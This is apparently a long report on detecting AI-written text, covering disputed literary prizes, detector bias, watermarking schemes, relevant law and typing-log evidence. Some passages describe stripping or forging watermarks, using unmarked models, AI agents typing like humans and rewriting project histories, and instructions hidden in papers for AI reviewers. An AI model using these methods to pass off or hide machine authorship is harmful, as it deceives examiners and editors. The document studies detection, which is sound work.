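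Another informal test is also weak. In *Stylometric Summer*, the blogger anotherpanacea gave a GPT-5 model the first 500 words of Nazir's story and asked it to continue in the same voice. A capable model can imitate almost any author after 500 words, so the close resemblance, which looked damning at first, was likely whether or not AI wrote the original.

The foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories without using detectors. On 22 June, Farook announced that the foundation had interviewed all five regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges, and was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories (*2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026). Granta ended the partnership anyway. ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story* reports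 that Granta's board no longer wanted to publish work it had no editorial control over, though Granta kept the stories online. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

The public still cannot check the foundation's conclusion. Farook's statement lists the kinds of evidence but does not describe any particular draft, mention an outside specialist, or indicate how often a review like this would clear a writer who had used AI. It is also unclear why Pangram flagged the story. If Nazir has fiction that he dictated before ChatGPT existed, testing it would show whether his way of working triggers the detector.

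It was also unclear what counted as AI use. Ilo, who won the African regional prize in 2020, observed in *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* (2026) that the entry rules required original work but had no clause on AI. A writer who used AI to tidy the grammar could still honestly deny using it to write the story. The foundation has since postponed the 2027 prize until January 2027 while it reviews its rules and procedures.

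### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter". The journalist Vauhini Vara argued in The Atlantic that the story seemed to be AI-generated. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the program had flagged almost all of the story, and that the company puts its error rate at 1 in 24,000. Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own work.

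The prize's trustees opened a review on 11 October and announced a month later that the award stood. According to the Caine Prize, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator also analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The trustees found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

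Tuhin Chakrabarty, who researches AI writing, was not persuaded. In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026), he reports that Pangram classified two stories Kundizeza wrote in 2018 and 2021 as entirely human-written, but a guest post from 2025 as entirely AI-written. He wondered whether Kundizeza had edited "The Blue Fighter" with Grammarly, a writing assistant that now includes generative AI.

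Checking Kundizeza's older work was the right kind of test, and the result counts against the idea that his ordinary style triggers the detector. But two stories are a small sample, and a writer's style can change in four years. The drafts count in his favour, though hours of editing are better evidence that someone worked on the text than of where each sentence came from. Neither the test nor the drafts settle the matter for an outsider, and the trustees had access to interviews and documents that their critics had not seen.

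### Are detectors biased against African writers?

The argument had moved from one story to racial bias by December, when Bartlett (2026) covered the Caine decision for NPR in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*. Critics charge that detectors wrongly flag African writers more often than others and, separately, that readers and publishers are quicker to suspect African writers of using AI.

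The case for the first charge begins with how writers were taught English. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes a client who asked him to rewrite a proposal with a more human touch. He concedes that his writing shares features with ChatGPT's, such as balanced sentences and frequent transitional phrases. Timi Olagunju traces such habits to the formal English that schools teach in former British colonies in *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, an August 2026 essay in the Pan African Review. Olagunju cites the 2023 test by Liang and colleagues but allows that newer detectors may perform differently.

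If formal African English triggered Pangram, the program should also flag African writing from before language models spread. The blogger Cremieux tested this on 150 articles that The Pan African Review published before 2024. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that Pangram flagged none of them. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024 and then sharply in 2025 and 2026, and Pangram judged Olagunju's essay to be entirely AI-written. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the program had not trained on the old articles, which could otherwise have explained why they passed.

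This is good evidence against a large bias. Schools did not suddenly change how they taught English in 2024, so schooling cannot explain the rise. But zero flags in 150 articles rules out only false positive rates above about 2%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 for these writers and 1 in 10,000 for everyone else, the bias would be tenfold, yet a sample of 150 would contain no wrong flags 86% of the time. Chakrabarty makes the opposite mistake when he says that a racist detector would flag most or all African books, because a detector could be seriously unfair and still flag very few.

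The articles are also journalism, while the prizes are for fiction. The critic Lina Abushouk, whom Global Voices quotes, argues that literary taste had already turned postcolonial fiction into a formula, so a language model can reproduce it convincingly. A person who follows the same formula might then write like the model. The older Commonwealth winners are a better test of this, and among roughly 70 winning stories, Pangram flagged work by only three writers. However, the stories had been on Granta's website for years, so Pangram may have trained on some of them.

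People who read a great deal of AI prose may start to write like it, and no test on old texts can exclude this explanation. Alex Kirshner, a journalist quoted in The Week, worries that he has begun to internalise how a chatbot thinks, and now rewrites his own sentences until Pangram no longer flags them. Testing for this would require having people write new work under observation.

In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the computational linguist Emily Bender objects to how companies report accuracy, pointing out that some of Pangram's case studies report only one of the two kinds of error. In one, Pangram missed 2 of 1,000 texts by a Gemini model. In another, it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Bender regards the perfect score as a warning sign, because test essays may have been in the training data.

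She is right that each of those pages reports only one kind of error, but others, including Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas, have measured both kinds in the same test, and Pangram did well in both studies. A detector may have been trained on any published collection of essays used to test it. Whitcomb avoided this problem by testing Pangram on two unpublished science-fiction novels he had written years before ChatGPT, along with some recent drafts. Pangram flagged none of the 80,000 words, but one person wrote them all.

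Bender's warning about applying a tool's overall accuracy to a particular text is harder to answer, because an assessor can't tell from an average which group a writer belongs to. That is a reason to test the detector on writing like the disputed text rather than to ignore the flag, since any estimate of a test's reliability has to come from a group of cases.

The second charge, about suspicion, does not depend on the detector's accuracy. If people check African prizewinners more often than other authors, African writers will receive more false accusations even from a detector that treats everyone alike. Tests of Pangram on old articles don't measure who gets checked. *A sociolinguistic approach to AI detectors* cites a 2024 Common Sense Media survey in which Black American teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to report that someone at school had flagged their work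 as AI. The difference could come from biased software or from teachers who checked some pupils more than others. Chakrabarty, who dismisses the charge against current detectors, still found it uncomfortable that the accused authors in several recent publishing scandals were of the same race.

### What standard of proof should a penalty need?

Courts demand more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. In common-law countries, most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An institution can apply the same idea by deciding how much worse it is to punish an innocent writer than to let a guilty one go. If it considers wrongful punishment ten times as bad, it should punish only when the odds of guilt are better than 10 to 1, which means a probability above about 91%.

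If the 1% detector flags an essay at the university where 20% of essays are AI-written, the probability that the essay is AI-written is about 96%, which meets this standard. At the university where 2% are AI-written, the probability is only 65%. But it seems unfair to punish the student at the first university on that basis, because a student at the second could hand in an identical essay, receive the same flag and face no penalty, just because fewer of their classmates used AI. Evidence about the particular student, such as an inability to explain the essay, avoids this problem.

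Jabarian and Imas's policy cap protects honest writers in a different way, by limiting the false positive rate. Under a cap of 0.5%, a detector flags no more than 1 in 200 honest texts, whatever other people do. If all 7,806 entries to the Commonwealth Prize had been human, a detector at that cap would still have flagged about 39 of them. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, it would probably have flagged one or none. A cap limits only the average risk, so a group with an unusual style could still face a much higher one.

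Both prizes concluded that a detector's result was not enough by itself. Farook called detectors useful indicators that cannot provide conclusive evidence. Olagunju proposes that no school, publisher or employer should penalise anyone solely because of a score or a suspicious phrase, and that the accused should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it. Under these rules, some people who used AI will escape penalty, especially if they prepare a convincing set of drafts. An institution that cannot accept this would do better to change how it collects work than to lower its standard of proof.

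A flag can still justify asking a writer privately for notes and a conversation. This takes some of an innocent person's time and causes some worry, so a probability well below 91% may be enough. A public accusation needs stronger evidence, because a later acquittal may not undo the harm. James O'Sullivan, a scholar quoted by Global Voices, objected to a world in which a detector screenshot and a social media post are enough to name someone as a fraud. Reijers (2026), in *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, makes a related point by imagining a parent who writes a program that detects cheating. The parent does some good by giving it to their child's teacher, who talks to the class. The parent then starts checking schools around the world that they know nothing about. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but only the teacher knows the pupils and can hear their side.

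Publishers and agents can also do a writer great harm without finding that the writer used AI. The Nigerian writer Jerry Falade reportedly received an offer of more than $2 million for his first crime novel before his agents withdrew the book, saying they could no longer verify how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. Agents may decline to sell a book they have doubts about, but the writer's loss is as large as most penalties, and he now has to prove that he wrote the book himself.

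## Can AI text be marked when it is generated?

AI companies can mark text while their models write it, and since August 2026 European law has required companies that serve the EU to do so. The usual mark is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but a test can detect. Detectors such as Pangram infer AI authorship from style, whereas a watermark test looks for a pattern the provider added deliberately, so its false positive rate can be very low and known in advance. But the test works only on text from models that add a watermark, and only if the passage is long enough and still close to what the model wrote.

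### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that shows the principle clearly. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark changes the scores first:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
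2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size. The same key and the same previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a small fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks the next token from the resulting probabilities, and the software makes a new split for the token after that.

A bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in one experiment, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the green tokens together had a probability of 50%, the bonus raises it to 88%. When only one continuation makes sense, the bonus changes almost nothing. "Obama" after "Barack" might have a probability of 99.9%, and if it is on the red list, the bonus lowers that only to 99.3%.

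Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model. A person who knows nothing of the lists will use green tokens about half the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. For 200 tokens and a vocabulary that is half green, the expected green count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1. If 140 tokens are green, z is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7. The chance that unmarked text would score this high is below one in ten million.

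Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z exceeded 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200 and gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They used a small open model to generate about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens. On average, about 160 of the tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. It mainly missed passages with very predictable wording, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

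If a university checked 50,000 human-written essays a year for a watermark with one key, a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean one or two wrong flags. Epoch AI's test of commercial detectors did not rule out 300 wrong flags for the same number of essays. However, the university would have to check for each provider's watermark separately, and with ten keys the expected number of wrong flags would rise to about 15.

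The low rate should also hold for writers with an unusual style. Someone who writes in a second language with a narrow vocabulary may look predictable to a detector, but should be no more likely than anyone else to use green tokens. Repetition can raise the rate, however. If a writer uses the same two-token name thirty times and the key happens to make that pair green, a naive test counts it thirty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

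### SynthID-Text

The green-list bonus makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament and can mark text without this effect.

Suppose the tournament has three rounds. The software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can be drawn several times. It uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every word a value of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. This leaves four candidates, then two, then the one word that the model writes. To test a text later, the provider recalculates these values and averages them over all the words. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

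How far the average rises above 0.5 depends on how uncertain the model was about the next word. When two different words meet in the first round, the winner has the value 1 unless both have 0, so it has the value 1 three times in four. When both candidates are the same word, the round makes no difference and the value is 1 half the time. If "overcast" and "grey" are the only possible words and are equally likely, the candidates differ in half of all pairings, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If the model is certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the tournament leaves no mark.

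Across many contexts, the key favours "overcast" as often as "grey", so each word keeps its usual frequency. Nature Asia's summary of the paper calls this the non-distortionary mode. A second, distortionary mode makes the mark easier to detect but slightly lowers the quality of the text.

Google tested the non-distortionary mode on real users by serving a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates did not differ significantly from the unmarked model's. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The trial is strong evidence that a provider can mark ordinary chatbot answers without annoying its users. It did not measure how often the mark survives when a student reworks an essay before handing it in.

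### Which models carry a mark

Until recently, an examiner could expect a text watermark from only one major Western provider. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in November that Google marked text with SynthID, but found no text watermark at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed one but held it back, partly because of tampering and partly because it feared stigmatising people who are not native speakers of English. Its concern was that people who rely on a chatbot for correct English would submit marked text more often, not that the watermark would produce false positives.

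Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that watermark their text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The models use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide, and most also use it when customers access them through other companies' cloud services. With some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

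In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a staff member first said that text from Gemini's programming interface was unmarked, then later corrected this, saying it was marked. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to extend its marks to text, but ChatGPT did not yet have a text watermark, according to the newsletter God of Prompt.

Outsiders can hardly check such statements without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do so for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. He asked the model thousands of times to copy out a phrase with a string of digits and then name one of four fruits. Because the key works on the preceding tokens, a watermark should shift the choice of fruit depending on the digits. Ten versions of a published test detected no watermark. A redesigned test found that the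 probability of the model's preferred fruit varied by 0.57 between digit strings, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked.

Even that result was inconclusive under the plan Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digit strings more often than others. An unmarked model from another company also showed a shift of the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic marked the two comparison models and one of them developed a shift like Fable's. Thousands of controlled requests barely revealed whether a model carried a watermark, so an examiner with one essay and no key could not find one.

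### Undetectable watermarks

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, the cryptographers Christ, Gunn and Zamir turn this secrecy into a guarantee. They define a watermark as undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, however many queries it makes. This also guarantees that marking doesn't noticeably worsen the answers, because a program could use any noticeable difference to tell the two models apart.

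The green-list watermark fails this standard, because anyone who repeatedly asks the model to continue the same word will eventually see that some continuations are too common. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid this repetition by having the model write the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness, until the opening is so unpredictable that it will almost never recur. The software then combines that opening with the key to make the remaining choices, which look exactly like random ones to anyone without the key.

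Even if people can't detect a watermark in a model's output, editing the text can still easily destroy it. The watermark also requires the model to have enough free choices in what it writes, so it doesn't work for a one-line answer.

### Short, predictable and rewritten text

Watermark tests, like detectors, have less evidence to use in short texts. If 70% of the tokens are green, z is 5.7 for 200 tokens, 4.0 for 100 and 2.8 for 50. Unmarked text would reach a z of 2.8 a few times in a thousand.

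Mixing in human writing also weakens the mark. Suppose a student writes 800 tokens unaided and adds the 200-token passage with 140 green tokens. About 540 of the essay's 1,000 tokens will be green, and z falls from 5.7 to 2.5, a score that more than one in 200 unmarked essays would reach. The examiner can test each part of the essay separately, but every extra test raises the chance of wrongly flagging an essay written without AI.

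Predictable text carries little of the watermark, however long it is. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's title *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Computer code, formulas and standard definitions also leave a model few choices about what to write next, so a watermark will be stronger in a reflective essay than in a worked physics problem.

Light editing does not remove the mark from a long text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all green. If someone changed 200 of them without knowing the lists, about 800 would remain green, giving a z of 19. Someone who knew the lists and chose the 200 most damaging changes would still leave 600, giving a z of 6.3. Anthropic expects its own mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and says one could then dispute whether the text is still AI-generated.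 That may be a fair point for a publisher, but a rewritten essay that keeps the model's argument would still mislead an examiner who wanted to know whether the student could construct one.

A watermark depends on who chose the words, which is often not what the assessor cares about. A paper that Claude translated from a researcher's own Portuguese will be fully marked, because Claude chose every English word, while an essay that a student wrote by hand from Claude's outline will be unmarked. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI watermark in them. This is right about translation, but the risk is much lower for proofreading, because the model mostly copies the writer's words and makes few choices that could carry a mark.

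### Forged marks and unmarked models

Someone may also try to forge a watermark. A person could change a few words of a marked answer so that it means something else, and the result would still test as the model's work. The more editing a watermark survives, the more of these changes a forger can make. An attacker might also learn enough of the pattern from a model's answers to imitate it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) proposes to prevent forgery with a form of digital signature. For most assessed work the danger is limited, because the institution holds the submitted copy and an accuser cannot add a mark to it afterwards. However, a dishonest co-author or translator could add one before submission.

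Open-weight models are a larger gap. Their developers publish the model itself, so users can run it on their own computers with software that leaves out the watermark. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) attempts to put the mark in the model's parameters instead, where users cannot simply switch it off. This would help only if developers chose to release marked models, and it would not affect the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

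Providers that don't take part in marking leave the same gap. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission's list of companies that had signed its code on marking AI output included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A company that has not signed may still mark its text, and has the same legal duties if it serves the EU. But a student can avoid marked text by using any good model that doesn't add marks. Some conferences avoid depending on providers by hiding instructions in papers so that a model reviewing them uses set phrases.

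### Is every watermark removable?

Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark, whatever its design, can withstand a determined attacker. Their proof assumes that the attacker can judge how good an answer to a given prompt is, and can change an answer slightly with a reasonable chance of keeping its quality.

The attacker starts with a marked answer, makes a small random change, keeps the change if the answer is still good enough, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is in effect a random choice among all good answers to the prompt, regardless of the starting text. Most good answers are unmarked, so a test that still flagged the attacker's text would also have to flag many unmarked ones, and its false positive rate could not be low. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also applies to cryptographic schemes.

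*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) explains that the proof also requires that small changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through bad ones. The proof also assumes that the attacker can take as many steps as needed for the random walk's position to stop depending on where it started.

The assumptions hold only roughly in practice. Language models can make small changes and judge quality, but they make mistakes at both, and small losses in quality that they miss can add up over hundreds of steps. Some texts are also hard to change gradually. An essay that argues for one cause of a war cannot turn by single-word steps into an equally good essay for another cause, since the versions in between would contradict themselves. The theorem therefore rules out a watermark that nobody could ever remove, but it does not establish how much work removal takes. This is rarely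 the deciding issue for universities and journals, because a student willing to do that much work has easier options, such as using an unmarked model or spending an evening rewriting the text.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments to the Act had entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission.

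The duty has exceptions that matter for assessed work. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that it excludes systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Another firm, William Fry, reads the Commission's guidelines as excluding source code, so programming teachers cannot count on AI-generated code being marked.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is more specific. Signatories must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. They must also attach signed metadata, a record stored alongside the content, to files such as PDFs and Word documents. Copying the text into a new document removes the metadata, so an examiner who receives a pasted essay can check only for the watermark.

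The Act puts these duties on companies and hardly any on the people who submit the work. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) lists students using AI to write their homework as an example of personal use, which is exempt from the Act's duties for users. The provider must still mark the text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that a separate duty to disclose AI-generated text generally covers only published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and that it does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty does not cover an essay, a job application or a confidential peer review. Whether the author has to disclose using AI depends on the institution's own rules.

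California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European duty. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects them. It does not cover text, so it does not require any marking that an examiner or editor could look for in a written submission.

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text. Providers must add a visible label to text in certain services and a hidden label to file metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Users may ask for output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules forbid malicious removal of labels, but a student who copies only the body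 of an answer copies neither the visible label nor the metadata.

### Can an examiner or editor check for the marks?

The European code requires signatories to offer a free way to detect their marks. For watermarks in free-form text, they may limit access to verified expert users, because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. The code lists educational and research organisations, independent researchers and the media among these users. It does not mention employers, so a company that wants to check cover letters has no clear right to use the detection tool.

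Access to text detectors is still uneven. Anthropic's is in private preview, and universities can apply to use it. When Google's staff last answered on the forum, the company had no public or self-service tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models, and its detection portal handled only images, video and audio. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their detection systems work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the text that shows which detector to use. Until then an examiner has to approach each provider separately.

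The code would remove the concern about consent and ownership that kept the Commonwealth Foundation from using detectors. Signatories may use a submitted text for detection and little else, and must delete it straight afterwards. On request, they must also supply a digitally signed result that identifies the exact text and the time of the check. A student accused on the basis of a watermark could then at least show which version the university had tested.

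A positive result from a good test for a mark would be better evidence of AI involvement than most detector flags. But Anthropic says a detected mark is a signal that Claude processed the text, and that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A university that bans all AI assistance might need little more evidence than that, but one that allows translation or polishing would still have to ask the student what Claude did.

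### Why a missing mark does not show human authorship

If the test finds no watermark, a person may have written the text, or it may have come from an unmarked model, from a model whose provider had not yet introduced its watermark, or from a provider whose key the examiner cannot use. The text may also be too short or too predictable to carry a detectable mark, or someone may have rewritten it. Anthropic's detector detects only Claude's mark, so it would not flag a fully marked answer from Gemini.

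A negative result should reassure an examiner more when the test would have caught a larger share of AI texts. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays and the available tests can find a mark in 60% of those. The tests flag 120 essays, and 80 of the remaining 880 are AI-written, so the probability that an essay is AI-written falls from 20% to 9% when no mark is found. If the tests can find a mark in only 30% of the AI essays, it falls to 15%.

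The share of AI text that carries a watermark is likely to be lowest among people who are trying to deceive. A student who doesn't know about watermarks, or who believes that the rules allow a chatbot, will paste in marked text, while one who expects a check can choose a model that doesn't watermark its output. If universities treated the absence of a watermark as proof of human authorship, they would most readily clear the students who had planned ahead. Evidence that a person did the work has to come from their writing process, for example from drafts or signed records.

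## Can people prove that they did the work themselves?

Writers can often show that they took part in producing a text (presence) and that they entered the words (typing). It is much harder to show that they supplied the ideas and judgments that the assessor wants to learn about (thinking). They can offer drafts, typing records, signed files, certificates, identity checks and live explanations as evidence. People tend to treat all of these as proof that someone "did the work", which can mean presence, typing or thinking.

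Any of these can be true without the others. Jamir Nazir, who says he dictates his fiction, could do all of the thinking and very little typing. Someone who types out another person's handwritten novel does none of the thinking.

### A student who retypes an AI draft

Suppose a student has to write an essay at home in an editor that records every keystroke. She passes an identity check, then asks a chatbot on her phone for the essay and types it out over an hour, changing a few phrases.

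If a student retypes an essay that an AI wrote, the identity check and the log will correctly show that she was there and typed every word, and the saved versions will show the essay growing from a blank page. In *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, the writing teacher Mills warned that an early version of one such tool, Grammarly Authorship, would label retyped AI output as human, even though the person typed the text without thinking it up.

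Her typing rhythm might reveal that she copied the essay, because people who copy tend to pause and revise less than people who compose. She might also be unable to explain the essay to a teacher. If she had told an AI agent to operate the editor for her, the claim that she typed the essay would also be false, and the only true claim left would be that she was present at the login.

### Drafts and version history

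A version history is a series of timestamped saved versions of a document. Many word processors keep one automatically, so it takes almost no effort, and it works whether people type or dictate. But it exposes abandoned ideas and private notes to whoever reads it. It also helps people who revise on screen more than those who plan in their heads or write the first draft by hand.

Drafts on a writer's own computer are weak evidence unless the assessor already trusts the writer, since people can edit files and change their dates. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a programming course in which some students had AI agents add filler to meet a required number of lines of code. The course demanded a complete record of the work, and every case the researchers found was visible in it. Some students had left notes announcing the filler. But the researchers could count only the cases they found,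 and they point out that an agent can also write backdated plans and rewrite a project's history. They recommend checking the student's record against a log the student doesn't control, such as the one kept by the website that hosts the code. In their study, that log exposed rewritten histories.

An outside log can show when text appeared, but not where the ideas came from. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) describes a workshop of computing teachers who were collecting chat logs, reflections and accounts of how students' code had developed, but were reluctant to grade them. Students left out some uses of AI or disclosed only the harmless ones, and an AI agent could write a plausible account of a process that never happened. Nobody at the workshop could name a kind of process evidence that AI could not generate.

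### Typing logs and replays

Some tools record much more than saved versions. Grammarly says its Authorship feature separates typed text from text pasted from a website or an unknown source and lets the writer switch recording off. Turnitin Clarity, a paid add-on, shows instructors pasted text, typing patterns, time spent and draft history, according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails* (2025). Humanly, a free research system, also records when the writer leaves the editing window and issues a signed certificate with a replay of the session.

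A replay is most informative when the AI use happens inside the recorded editor. Instructors who watched replays for *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, could see that one student had pasted most of the assignment into ChatGPT and received a complete essay. Another had asked for help with grammar, spelling and vocabulary but had written most of the essay alone. If the first student had used ChatGPT on a phone and retyped the result, the replay would have shown no chat. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanly* that their certificates cannot rule out that a writer retyped or dictated AI text from another device.

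Keystroke logs also contain sensitive data. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 100 keystrokes were enough to pick out one person among 1,000. A log that a university collects to check one essay could therefore identify the same student elsewhere. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) proposes storing only the times of keystrokes, rounded to 5 milliseconds. Rounding changes a one-second pause by less than 0.5% but a tenth-of-a-second gap by up to 5%, so it obscures personal typing rhythm more than pauses for thought. Condrey estimated the privacy benefit with a model and did not measure it.

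Using records of the writing process as proof of authorship creates access problems mainly for disabled writers. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while composing. Condrey notes that screen readers, braille displays and eye-gaze keyboards add delays unrelated to thinking, and that motor impairments can make typing slow and irregular. Mills found in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that a test version of the tool wrongly marked dictated text as pasted from another source. A teacher who relied on that report would have suspected a student for using an ordinary accessibility tool.

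### Can typing rhythm reveal copying?

*Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 essays that paid workers had composed with 500 that other workers had retyped. On average, composers deleted about 115 words and went back to insert text about 33 times, compared with 17 words and 4 times for copyists. A classifier trained on such measures misjudged 3 of 300 essays not used in its training.

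But the copyists had been told to reproduce the text word for word and had no reason to hide what they were doing. In at least one of the three errors, a genuine writer was mistaken for a copyist, and the researchers suggest that people who plan carefully and type with few corrections can look like copyists.

Mehta and colleagues ran experiments that were closer to real cheating. In one, 34 people answered questions unaided and later typed out answers from ChatGPT. In another, 90 people reworded the AI's answers as they typed. The two models that did best on retyped text misclassified about 4% of one class and 12–14% of the other. On reworded text, their error rates were between 16% and 27%. A third model did better on reworded text, misclassifying about 17% of each class.

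The paper defines its two error rates inconsistently, so the share of honest writers flagged could be either 4% or 12–14%. Even 4% would be high. At that rate, in the university where AI wrote 20 of 1,000 essays, the models would flag about 39 honest students and 17 of the 20 who used AI, so about 70% of the flags would be wrong.

These figures may also be optimistic. Everyone wrote unaided in the first session and used ChatGPT in the second, so the models may partly have learned to tell first sessions from second ones. When Mehta and colleagues trained the two better models on other collections of typing data and tested them on data from their own study, one error rate rose to around 90%. Both models also misclassified forged typing data until the researchers retrained them on similar forgeries.

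Condrey, whose company works in this field, looks for a more specific sign of thinking, longer pauses before difficult passages. The correlation between difficulty and pause length was 0.35 to 0.55 when people composed and below 0.15 when they copied. However, those figures come from different groups doing different tasks, and Condrey calls for a study in which the same people do both. A classifier built on seven typing measures, including a rough version of this correlation, achieved an AUROC of 0.83 on data from 4,971 writers, which is far too low for a disciplinary case.

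Condrey recommends comparing a student's typing with their own past typing, which might help slow or unusual typists. But *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites earlier research in which only a few typing measures stayed even moderately stable when the same person wrote on a different question. A change in typing rhythm might mean only that the student found the second essay harder.

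### AI agents at the keyboard

A newer problem with typing logs is that AI agents can operate a browser or editor themselves. An agent can open an assignment, compose an answer and type it one key at a time, so the log records keystrokes that no person made.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent wrote 20 short essays in their editor, sometimes with instructions to behave like a person. Their typing detector caught 17 of the 20 sessions and flagged none of the 17 sessions by people. With so few human sessions, a detector that wrongly flags 16% of them on average would still have a 5% chance of making no errors. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same logs without special training and caught 18 of the agent's sessions, but it wrongly flagged one person.

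*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and wrote forum replies on a test website. Some of the agents pasted whole answers or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the screen. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detector detected only one.

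The classifier was trained on examples of all seven agents, so the result does not show that it would catch a new one. Wang and colleagues expect that future agents may behave more like people. For now, an editor that looks for automated typing can probably catch many students who hand the task to an agent, but it can't catch the student with the phone, who does the typing.

### Signed files and "human authored" labels

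A Content Credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition. The credential's signature lets a reader detect later tampering, but C2PA (2025) says that a credential does not establish whether the recorded history is true. The history may also be incomplete, because someone can edit a file with software that does not update the record.

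The maker of the software usually signs the record, so a reader has to trust that company. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) describes an addition that lets a named person prove they control a digital identity and state their role. If the student's word processor signed her retyped essay this way, the signature would be valid, but her claim to be the author would still be misleading.

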